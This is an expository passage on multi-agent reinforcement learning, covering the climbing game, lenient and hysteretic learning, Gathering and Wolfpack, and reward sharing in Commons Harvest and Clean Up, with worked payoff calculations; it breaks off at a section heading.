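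### Why the learners stop at 7

At the start of training both agents explore, so each faces a partner that acts more or less at random. If the partner picks each action a third of the time, the row agent's average for A is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3. The full set of averages is:

| Action | Row agent's average | Column agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

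Both agents therefore abandon A, the only action that can lead to 11, and move to C, where they receive 5.

The agents don't stay at (C, C). While the column agent mostly plays C, the row agent can get 6 from B instead of 5 from C, but it switches only once the column agent explores rarely enough. Suppose the column agent plays something other than C in a fraction ε of rounds, split evenly between A and B. The row agent then gets an average of 6 − 17.5ε from B and 5 − 5ε from C, so B is better when ε is below 0.08. Once the row agent plays B, the column agent can get 7 from B instead of 6 from C. By the same calculation, it switches to B when the row agent explores in less than about 5 per cent of rounds.

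The climb ends at 7. If either agent alone switches to A, both receive −30, and a lone switch to C also lowers the payoff, so the pair is at a Nash equilibrium, as it would be at 11. Neither agent has any reason to switch to A first. Against a partner that mixes A and B, A is the row agent's best choice only if the partner plays A at least 73 per cent of the time. In the run that Claus and Boutilier plot, the learners followed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there.

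Selfishness can't explain why the agents' collective return is 14 per round when it could be 22, because they have a common reward. Replacing each agent's reward with the group's total, which solved the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, would only double every number in the table. A lack of memory or patience isn't the obvious cause either, since the payoff table is the same in every round, whatever happened before.

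The effect that drives both agents away from A is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe it as learners preferring a worse equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary actions from the partner. The best outcome is surrounded by large penalties, so the learners settle for lower but safer payoffs. In the climbing game, they can still move from 5 up to 7. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a similar game with 10, 6 and 4 on the diagonal, in which the safest outcome is an equilibrium. Learners that start with an exploring partner go straight to the 4 and stay there, because neither can gain by changing its action alone.

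### Agents that know about the 11

It might seem that the agents simply lack information. Claus and Boutilier tested this with joint-action learners, which observe their partner's moves. A joint-action learner keeps a separate estimate for each of the nine cells and, as in fictitious play, counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It then values its own action a as

EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b) × (share of past rounds in which the partner played b)

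where the sum runs over the partner's actions b. Such an agent can have the whole payoff table in memory, including the 11, and still avoid A. Its weighted average comes to more or less the same number that an independent learner reaches without seeing the partner at all.

Claus and Boutilier's experiments support this. In a simple game that pays 10 when the agents match and 0 when they don't, independent and joint-action learners both soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat faster over 100 trials. Claus and Boutilier also used a penalty game, whose payoff table has 10 in two opposite corners, a penalty k in the other two corners, 2 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. Joint-action learners reached a 10 less often as the penalty grew, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. At k = −100, either action that can lead to a 10 averages −30 against a partner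 choosing at random, while the central action averages 0.7, and the learners are virtually certain to converge to the 2.

*Independent Learning Approaches*, Palmer's (2020) doctoral thesis, shows how abrupt the change can be. Independent Q-learners reached a reward of 10 in 99.97 per cent of 10,000 runs when k was −10, but never did when k was −100 and the other settings were the same.

Claus and Boutilier show that either kind of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration and the learning rate both decline in a suitable way. But the guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners reach, and Claus and Boutilier doubt its practical value in complicated games, because declining exploration makes each further step of the climb slower.

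They also point out that leaving a poor equilibrium can be seen as an investment. Suppose one agent switches from B to A, and its partner keeps playing B for k rounds before following. The first agent gives up 7 per round for ever in return for k rounds of −30 and then 11 per round for ever, which is worthwhile when

γᵏ ≥ 37/41

With k = 1, γ must be at least 0.90, and with k = 10 it must be at least 0.99. Patience therefore matters here only if the agent expects its partner to follow. A naive learner expects that switching to A would lose it 37 in every round from then on, whatever the value of γ.

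### Discounting the bad results

Most of the repairs assume that a low payoff may result from the partner's choice of action, and that the partner will learn to choose better. They account for this learning only crudely. The agent values an action by the payoff it could bring once the partner has learned to match it, but doesn't model how the partner learns.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, takes this furthest. In a repeated game, its update is

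Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

so the agent remembers the best payoff that each action has ever brought and ignores everything else. In the climbing game the row agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, the column agent's become 11, 7 and 6, and both choose A. The method also needs a way to break ties. In the penalty game, both corner actions have a best payoff of 10, and two optimistic agents could keep choosing different corners. A distributed Q-learner therefore changes its policy only when it finds something better than its current choice, which keeps both agents at the first good combination they discover.

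Claus and Boutilier encountered the same tie when they tested optimistic joint-action learners. Agents that explored according to each action's best payoff did poorly in the penalty game with k = −10. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action reached a payoff of 10 every time, as did agents that averaged the best payoff with the expected one. These experiments were preliminary, and both successful methods require agents to observe their partner's actions.

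Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, is less extreme. It raises an estimate at the normal rate α but lowers it at a smaller rate β:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r is at least Q(a), and Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) otherwise

Against a random partner, each estimate settles roughly where the upward and downward corrections balance. With β at a tenth of α, a common setting, both agents' estimates for action A settle at 6.7. The row agent's estimates for B and C settle at 4.8 and 4.2, and the column agent's at 3.3 and 5.4, so A now has the highest estimate for both. For these payoffs, this holds as long as β is less than a seventh of α.

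Lenient learning changes its attitude over time. It starts out close to distributed Q-learning and gradually turns into ordinary Q-learning. In Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by half a per cent whenever the agent uses that action. If a payoff is below the current estimate, the agent ignores it with probability

e^(−1/(θT))

where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. At the default θ = 1, the agent ignores 98 per cent of disappointing payoffs at first, 37 per cent after about 780 uses of the action, and fewer than 1 per cent after about 1,100. The assumption is that early disappointments come mostly from a partner that is still exploring, while later ones reveal something about the game.

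### When the low payoffs come from chance

All of these methods can fail when a low payoff is due to chance rather than the partner's action. In one variant of the climbing game, the cell where both agents play B pays either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best payoff for each action now values B at 14 and prefers it to A. In a second variant, every cell has two equally likely payoffs that average to the original value.

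Wei and Luke compared the methods on all three versions, tuning each method separately for each game. Palmer lists the percentage of runs that ended at the best outcome:

| Method | Original game | Chance in one cell | Chance in every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Distributed | 100 | 28 | 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 75 | 26 |
| Lenient (LMRL2) | 100 | 99 | 90 |

The 17 per cent for ordinary Q-learning is probably luck. Its best setting in the original game was never to explore. If all estimates start at 0, agents with this setting choose at random until they receive a non-zero payoff, which six of the nine cells contain. After a positive payoff they keep repeating the same actions, and after a −30 one of them never chooses A again. They therefore settle on 11 only if it is the first non-zero payoff they receive, which has a probability of 1/6, or 16.7 per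 cent, close to the 16.6 per cent found in the experiment.

Distributed and hysteretic learning solve the original game completely but fail in most runs when the payoffs in every cell are random. An independent learner observes only that action B sometimes yields 14 and sometimes 0, which could equally be due to random payoffs or to a partner changing its action. A joint-action learner could distinguish these causes because it can average the payoffs within each cell before looking for the best cell.

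Lenient learning does much better, but its performance depends on tuning. With the values of θ that Wei and Luke chose, leniency falls to 37 per cent after about 4,000 uses of an action in the original game, 2,200 when one cell has random payoffs and 1,200 when every cell does. Leniency has to fall sooner when payoffs depend more on chance, but the agent has no advance information about which game it is playing. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) argues that hysteretic and lenient learning help agents discover cooperation but give them no principled way to keep it.

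### Optimism as risk-seeking

Garrido-Merchán notes that hysteretic and lenient learning rest on calculations like the ones above and not on a convergence theorem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to put optimism on a firmer footing. They replace the average payoff with a measure from the theory of risk, which for a single round is

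(1/λ) log E[e^(λr)]

where E stands for the average over the partner's behaviour. When λ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As λ grows, the good results count for more and the measure approaches the maximum. In the climbing game with a random partner and λ = 0.2, A is worth 6.0 to both agents and no other action is worth more than 4.5, so both would choose A.

The formula can also be read as a form of optimism. It equals the best payoff the agent could expect if it imagined the agents behaving better than they do, minus a penalty for how far the imagined behaviour departs from the real behaviour. A larger λ lowers the penalty for the same departure.

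Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea in a small gridworld with exact calculations. Two agents each control one coordinate of a shared position on a four-by-four grid that wraps around at the edges. The best policy is to reach (2, 2) quickly and stay there, but if one agent mistakenly moves its coordinate to 1 or 3, both receive −10. Staying at (4, 4) is a worse equilibrium but less sensitive to such mistakes. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at (4, 4), while optimistic learners spent most of theirs at (2, 2).

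In the second, harder test, two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the middle, and each learns from sampled experience. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting had a mean return of 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent advantage, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 to 4.1, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

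Their theory doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. They prove that a deterministic policy is a resting point of their method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, and in the climbing game the outcome with a reward of 7 is one such equilibrium. Optimism makes the agents less likely to settle there, but they still can. The sample-based version also assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the problem of chance remains open.

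Agents can miss the best outcome even when the action that leads to it has the higher average reward. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) gives an example in which both agents receive 12 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If they differ, the one that plays A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both should learn to play A. But suppose that in four rounds one agent happens to play A, B, A, B while the other plays B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions equally often but has received 0 every time it played A and 6 every time it played B, so both shift towards B.

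Corrado and Hanna's remedy is a central sampler that chooses both agents' actions during training and favours combinations that have come up too rarely. In three grid tasks, this raised the success rate by 10 to 19 percentage points over independent sampling, and it was the only method they tried that consistently found the best outcome in the climbing and penalty games. However, to isolate the effect of unlucky samples, they had rescaled the rewards in some of their games so that the average rewards favoured the best outcome from the start. In the original climbing game, the average rewards favour other outcomes, so more accurate samples would still make A look bad.

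## Gathering and Wolfpack: patient agents that defect more

In the games so far, an agent cooperates or defects by picking a single action. Outside such games, cooperation usually takes many steps, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two grid games to study this and varied the agents' discount factor. In both games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more.

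### Two games on a grid

In each game, two learning agents move around a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam.

In Gathering, agents collect apples, each of which earns 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a fixed period. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues therefore count frequent use of the beam as defection.

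In Wolfpack, the agents are two wolves that can hunt a prey together or defect by hunting alone. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward for each wolf is larger if both are within this radius.

Each agent is an independent deep Q-network (DQN). It uses the Q-learning rule from the first section, with a small neural network in place of the table. Its policy maps the current view to an action, without memory of earlier views. The agents are therefore reactive, naive and locally rational, but they are not myopic, because the default γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

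### From long episodes to a payoff table

To find out whether such a game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues reduce it to a two-by-two table. They first train agents under different conditions, some of which produce peaceful policies and others aggressive ones. They then pair the trained policies in every combination, let each pair play whole episodes, and average the total rewards. This gives the same four payoffs, R, P, S and T, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game is a social dilemma if

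- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The game of chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt, in which each hunter would cooperate if it could rely on the other, has only fear. Leibo and colleagues call a stochastic game a sequential social dilemma if it yields such a payoff table.

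Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on its settings.

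### Scarce apples and long absences

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering for 40 million steps and varied how fast apples grew back and how long tagged agents were out of the game. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or absences were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or absences were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed how often agents used the tagging beam, they almost always used it more.

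In Wolfpack, a higher reward for joint captures and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. In one, they met first and then went after the prey as a pair. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before closing in, as the foraging agent in the first section waited beside the heavy item.

The same learning rule produced peaceful or aggressive agents depending on the environment, so a high rate of tagging in one version of Gathering is weak evidence of how these learners behave in general.

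### Patience, experience and network size

The third experiment kept to the same two games and changed the agents. It varied γ, the number of past steps each agent stored and learned from, and the size of the neural network:

| Change to the agents | Tagging in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | more | more |
| More stored experience | less | less |
| Larger network | more | less |

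For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues think the effect of γ comes from the delay between tagging and its benefit. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent collects apples at a steady rate while its rival is present and at twice that rate when alone. To tag the rival, it has to stop collecting for 10 steps, after which the rival is gone for 25 steps, the period in the version of Gathering that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses. If the rival doesn't retaliate, tagging pays when the extra apples in the later 25 steps outweigh those lost in the first 10:

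γ¹⁰(2 − γ²⁵) > 1

The left-hand side is 1.11 at γ = 0.99 and 0.67 at γ = 0.9, and the threshold is at a γ of about 0.945. The patient agent therefore attacks, while the short-sighted one keeps picking apples. The pair loses the apples the attacker would have collected during its 10 steps of aiming. It doesn't recover them, because afterwards the attacker only collects what the two agents would have collected between them.

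The environment results also fit this calculation. A longer absence gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. But if apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, removing the rival gains the attacker nothing, so no value of γ makes an attack worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues found that even their more patient agents did not learn to defect when apples were very abundant.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains at once and suffers retaliation later, which is why patience can support cooperation. In Gathering, an attacker loses reward at first and gains later. The payoff table hides this difference because it sums each agent's rewards over an episode, so both games appear as prisoner's dilemmas. Retaliation is also harder in Gathering, because an agent that acts only on its current view cannot take earlier attacks into account.

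In Wolfpack, however, patient wolves hunted together less, and the delay does not explain this. Waiting for a partner delays the reward, so patience should make joint hunting more common. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a high γ makes learning harder, since each estimate then depends more heavily on other estimates that may still be wrong, and that joint hunting suffers because it is the more difficult skill.

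Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how difficult each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, tagging requires aiming at a moving opponent, while picking apples hardly depends on the opponent, so a larger network mainly helps the aggressor. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and hunting together requires coordination, so a larger network helps agents hunt together. More stored experience reduced defection in both games, which they attribute to agents learning to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

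These measurements count beam use and lone captures, so harm to the group is inferred from the payoff tables, in which two defectors receive less than two cooperators. Still, the effect is the opposite of what one would expect from the criticism of MARL. If short horizons caused self-interested agents to harm the group, raising γ should have made these agents more peaceful.

### Where patience supports cooperation

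Most studies from 2026 that vary γ in social dilemmas find that patience increases cooperation. The most general, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), derives conditions under which cooperation is stable for ordinary reinforcement learners. It uses the donation game, in which an agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent a larger benefit b.

One version resembles Gathering in what the agents can see. The environment is either productive or degraded, and an agent that cooperates gives the other b_A in the productive state but only b_B in the degraded one. The environment stays productive or recovers if both agents cooperate, and is degraded in the next round if either defects. Each agent sees the current state of the environment but not its partner's moves.

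Suppose both agents cooperate in every round. A single defection saves an agent c now and costs it b_A − b_B in the next round, so cooperation is stable when

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With c = 1, b_A = 4 and b_B = 2, the threshold is 1/2. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that couldn't see each other's moves could not sustain cooperation, however patient they were. Here the state of the environment lowers a defector's later reward, which is enough for a memoryless agent to cooperate if its γ is high enough.

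Reputation can do the same. In another version, agents meet changing partners and see a partner's reputation with probability q. When cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one, a policy of helping only partners with good reputations is stable if γq > c/b. If agents see reputations only half the time, the minimum γ is twice what it would be if they always saw them.

Learners that already cooperate will keep doing so if cooperation is stable, but other learners won't necessarily start, because defecting in every situation is also stable. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that started out defecting did learn to cooperate, helped by random fluctuations in the small samples they learned from. More patience doesn't always help, because grim trigger becomes unstable at high γ when agents make rare random moves. Pavlov, the policy that Q-learners reached in self-play,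 remains stable under the same conditions.

Simulations with many agents mostly agree with this picture:

- In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners interact with their neighbours on a lattice, and cooperation is negligible at γ of 0.7 or less, whatever the size of the neighbourhood.
- *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputations and finds a marked rise in cooperation with γ when the learning rate stays at 0.1.
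- *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) scans γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and finds that higher values generally favour cooperation.
- *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also includes reputations, but there cooperation is highest at a γ of about 0.9 and declines as γ approaches 1. The proposed reason is that expectations about the distant future drown out the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

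Language-model agents show a similar tendency in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which uses a donation game with gossip. Most of the models cooperated more as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, especially those trained for reasoning, though each condition had only five runs.

These results don't contradict the finding in Gathering. In the donation game, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward, and any benefit to the cooperator comes later, through a partner's response, a better reputation or a healthier environment. A higher γ gives more weight to later rewards, which come from cooperation in the donation game and from aggression in Gathering. Far more studies find that patience promotes cooperation, but most of them use games with the same reward structure as the donation game, so their number is weak evidence about games with a different structure. Wolfpack is harder to reconcile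 with these results.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied how many rounds ahead agents planned in the prisoner's dilemma. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation against tit-for-tat, but slightly reduced it when the agent's model of its partner contained little reciprocity, because the agent then foresaw more rounds in which cooperating earned nothing back.

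Random errors create another trade-off in choosing a horizon. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents sometimes defect by accident, and their partners have to judge whether a defection was intended. A longer horizon makes an agent better at recognising accidents. At a high error rate, an agent that considers one round can't forgive any defections, while one that considers five can forgive two. But the chance that both agents intend to cooperate throughout the horizon falls exponentially with its length, and at the same error rate it is already below one half for three rounds.

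### When discounting does the damage

In other settings, short-sightedness clearly harms the group. Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy*, model a large population of selfish agents that repeatedly choose among actions with different rewards and durations. An action takes longer when more agents choose it, as when many drivers use one road. Li and colleagues use a version of the price of anarchy: the worst possible ratio of the reward per unit of time under the best central plan to that at equilibrium. This ratio is 2 if agents maximise their long-run average reward, but it has no upper limit if they discount in the usual way, with any γ below 1.

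For example, suppose a single agent can choose between an action that brings 1 point after 1 step and one that brings 1,000 points after 100 steps. The slow action earns ten times as much per step. But at γ = 0.9, repeating the quick action forever has a discounted return of 9, while repeating the slow one has a return of about 0.03. A higher γ would reverse this choice, but at any γ below 1, the agent would prefer the quick action if the slow one took long enough, even at ten times the points per step.

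This example supports the criticism of myopia better than any of the social dilemmas do. But the loss comes from judging the agent by the long-run average when it has a different objective. The agent would make the same mistake alone, so the loss doesn't depend on a conflict between its interests and the group's.

### Two foragers and a distant reward

In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) examine a case in which a longer horizon has mixed effects on the group. Two foragers start at one end of a line, at a site that yields 1 point per step. A richer site lies at the other end, but neither forager knows about it until one arrives there. At each step, a forager makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise moves towards the best site it has found so far. When both are at the same site, they split its reward.

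Each forager's strategy is its ε, which stays fixed while it forages. Wolfe and Plotkin ask which pairs of strategies two self-interested foragers reach if they adjust ε in small steps from one game to the next. They call this adjustment "myopic", but γ is never below 0.999, so the foragers value rewards a thousand or more steps away.

In one example, the richer site is 4 steps away and yields 2.1 points per step, and the horizon is 5,000 steps. The best stable outcome is for one forager to stay while the other explores. From 83 per cent of starting points, however, both ended up exploring, which gave them only 84 per cent of the best stable collective payoff. Two explorers spend time travelling through empty sites, often leave the nearer reward uncollected, and have to share the richer one when both find it.

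Wolfe and Plotkin varied the distance, the reward and the horizon. They define a strict dilemma as a case where some Nash equilibrium is worse for the pair than another stable outcome. Strict dilemmas occurred in 48.1 per cent of the combinations of distance and reward at a horizon of 1,000 steps, 26.8 per cent at 5,000 and 14.2 per cent at a million. On this measure, patience helps the group. With a long enough horizon, it is often worthwhile for both foragers to search for the richer site, so what each prefers is also best for the pair.

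Wolfe and Plotkin also averaged the collective payoff that foragers reached from all starting points and compared it with the best attainable. By this measure, however, the largest shortfall grew as the horizon lengthened, probably because staying put remains stable against small changes in ε at every γ if the richer site is at least two steps away. A pair that never starts exploring misses the richer reward for the whole of a longer horizon.

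Sharing information helped in some cases where patience did not. When a forager that reached the richer site could signal this to the other, the only equilibrium in the example was that both explored until one succeeded, and the other then stayed at the nearer site. The collective payoff was 21 per cent higher than when both explored without signalling, and higher than any other pair of strategies could achieve without it.

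But signalling removed only a minority of the strict dilemmas in which both foragers explored, and it removed a smaller share as the horizon lengthened. Wolfe and Plotkin trace most strict dilemmas to a conflict of interest. At every horizon, in at least about 98 per cent of strict dilemmas, no better stable outcome would have given both foragers a higher payoff. One forager would have had to accept less to raise the pair's total, and an agent that maximises its own reward has no reason to do that, however far ahead it looks.

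## Commons Harvest and Clean Up: the same learner with own and shared rewards

Wolfe and Plotkin's foragers did badly mainly because each maximised its own reward. A direct way to test this kind of explanation is to keep the learner the same and change only the reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Willis and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine grid games, the best known of which are Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Both are sequential social dilemmas, like Gathering and Wolfpack, but for groups of seven.

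### Apples that need restraint and apples that need work

In Commons Harvest, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Apples grow in patches, and an empty spot can regrow its apple only if other apples remain nearby. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the chance of regrowth per step is 2.5 per cent with at least three apples within two squares, 0.5 per cent with two, 0.1 per cent with one and zero with none. Once an agent takes the last apple in a patch, the patch therefore stays empty for the rest of the episode.

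Suppose that one apple is left, with twelve empty spots close enough to regrow. An agent that has the patch to itself can take the apple for 1 point, or leave it and pick only what grows back, which is 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 apples per step. With discounting, this stream is worth 0.012 × γ/(1 − γ), or 1.19 at γ = 0.99 and 0.11 at γ = 0.9. The patient agent does better to leave the apple, and the short-sighted one to eat it. (The patient agent would do better still by letting the patch recover before it picks anything.)

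Now suppose that at each step there is a 10 per cent chance that another agent takes the apple. The stream then continues past each step with probability 0.9, which has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.89. Leaving the apple is now worth about 0.1, so the patient agent should eat it too. The agent looks short-sighted, although its discount factor is still 0.99.

Clean Up requires work instead of restraint. Apples grow in an orchard, but pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows their growth, and above a certain level of pollution no apples grow. Agents can clean the river, but cleaning earns them no direct reward and keeps them away from the orchard. All agents benefit when the river is cleaned, but each earns more if another agent does the cleaning.

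### One harvester, then twelve

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) examines how the presence of others affects a harvester. It used independent deep Q-networks much like those in Gathering, again with no memory and γ = 0.99. Neither the lack of memory nor the horizon prevented a single agent, alone on a small map, from learning to harvest sustainably and coming close to the best possible policy.

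Perolat and colleagues then trained twelve such agents together on a larger map. At first the agents wandered at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. As they became better at finding apples, they stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point in training, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The harvest later recovered because, once apples were scarce, the agents learned to use their tagging beam, which was like the one in Gathering. Tagging kept some agents out of the game at any given time, which reduced the pressure on the apples, and the collective return rose slightly above its original level. Aggression, the harmful choice in Gathering, partly made up for overharvesting here. In a variant without the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. When only one of the twelve could tag, it drove the others out of a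 territory and harvested sustainably inside it, while they depleted the rest of the map.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents in Harvest and in Clean Up. Agents that used a standard learning algorithm and their own rewards did not reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

### Changing only the reward

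Guo and colleagues' agents use independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a form of independent learning in which each agent changes its policy in small, bounded steps towards a higher return. In one condition each agent learns from its own reward, and in the other all agents learn from a shared reward, the group's total. In both conditions the agents see the same 11-by-11 window, γ is 0.99, and the learning rule does not account for the other agents' learning. The two conditions therefore differ only in their answer to the last of the four questions.

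| Game | Agents | Temptation | Collective return, own reward | Collective return, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (open map) | 7 | take the last apples | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 7 | leave the cleaning to others | 0 | 970 |
| Coins | 2 | take the other agent's coins | 39 | 164 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | keep one's tokens | 105 | 505 |

Coins has the same payoffs as the Coin Game in which Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA, so a coin of the collector's own colour adds 1 to the agents' combined reward and a coin of the other colour subtracts 1. If the agents collected the same number of coins in both conditions, and almost all were their own colour under the common reward, then about 62 per cent were their own colour under own rewards. In Gift Refinement, an agent can use up a token for 1 point or give it away, which turns it into three. Tokens can be tripled twice, so one can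 become nine. The common reward raised the return almost fivefold, more than one round of gifts could achieve with the same number of tokens.

The common reward also did better in the remaining five games, although the gain was smaller in some. In an arena version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the return rose from 144 to 227.

Guo and colleagues don't say explicitly whether their policies have a memory. They describe a convolutional network that processes the current view, and their published settings include no recurrent layer, so the policies appear to be strictly reactive. If they are, reactive agents can harvest six times as much with shared rewards as with their own, and reactivity alone doesn't explain the failure under own rewards. Memory might still have helped the self-interested agents, as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it made cooperation possible by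 allowing retaliation.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) supply this missing case for Harvest in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents with recurrent networks, each on its own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. Groups of two to four harvested sustainably in all five runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its part of the loss shrinks as the group grows. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the same agents had managed the apples well in smaller groups.

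The zero in Clean Up is harder to interpret. An agent may have to clean for many steps before any apples appear, and in the default game pollution builds up faster than one agent can remove it. Learners that explore at random may never discover that cleaning is useful. When Willis and colleagues slowed the pollution for small groups and started from a policy that already knew how to clean, self-interested agents did some cleaning. In one recording, three of them cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. Part of the difference between 0 and 970 may therefore come from how hard cleaning is to discover rather than from selfishness.

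### Schelling diagrams

A two-by-two payoff table can't represent seven agents, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One curve shows an agent's reward if it cooperates, and a second shows its reward if it defects. Where the defection curve is higher, an agent gets more reward by defecting. If that curve is higher everywhere, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. The group's loss is then the difference between the right end of the cooperation curve, where everyone cooperates, and the left end of the defection curve, where everyone defects.

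To draw such a diagram, researchers need policies that count as cooperation and defection. For these, Guo and colleagues use agents trained with the common reward and agents trained with their own reward, and mix them in different numbers. In open Harvest, they find that a single defector can ruin the harvest for the whole group. Under the regrowth rule, an agent that eats last apples can go from patch to patch and stop each one from regrowing, however many apples the others leave. The damage one agent can do also depends on the map, and Perolat and colleagues designed their larger map so that one agent alone could not strip it.

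The diagrams by Willis and colleagues differ slightly between the two games. In Harvest, an agent always gains by defecting, however many others defect, and the collective return rises with every additional cooperator. In Clean Up, the return jumps between one cooperator and two, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

### Sharing part of the reward

Own reward and common reward are the two ends of a scale. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define the points in between through reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

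rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Each agent keeps all of its own reward when s = 1, while at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total, which is a common reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. After the exchange, the cooperator bears a fraction s of this loss and receives 1 − s of the other's gain. Cooperating therefore increases its reward when 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3. At s = 0.6, an agent whose partner cooperates gets −1 if it cooperates and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2 if it defects. If its partner defects, it gets −1.8 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is the best response to either move, although each agent still keeps more than half of its own reward.

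The limit falls as the group grows, because each agent receives a smaller part of any one partner's gain. If an agent can give up 1 to give 2 to one of six others, the condition becomes 2(1 − s)/6 > s, so s must be below 1/4. The game's self-interest level is the highest s at which cooperating is an agent's best choice, whatever the others do. A low level means the agents' interests differ greatly.

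Nobody can calculate this level by hand for Harvest and Clean Up, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training in their later study. They took groups that had learned with their own rewards and lowered s step by step. In Harvest, the average collective return was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, and it changed little at lower values of s. They put the self-interest level at about 0.29 for Harvest and 0.25 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent keeps 29 per cent of the value of its own apples and receives about 12 per cent of the value of each other agent's.

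Even then, seven agents harvested less than one agent had alone. Willis and colleagues point out that, under a common reward, all seven would gain if one harvested and the other six waited in an empty corner, but the agents did not find this solution. As in the climbing game, a shared goal removes the conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee that agents find the best way to pursue it.

In Clean Up, sharing rewards changed how the agents divided the work. One of the three part-time cleaners began cleaning full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

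### Why sharing everything is not always best

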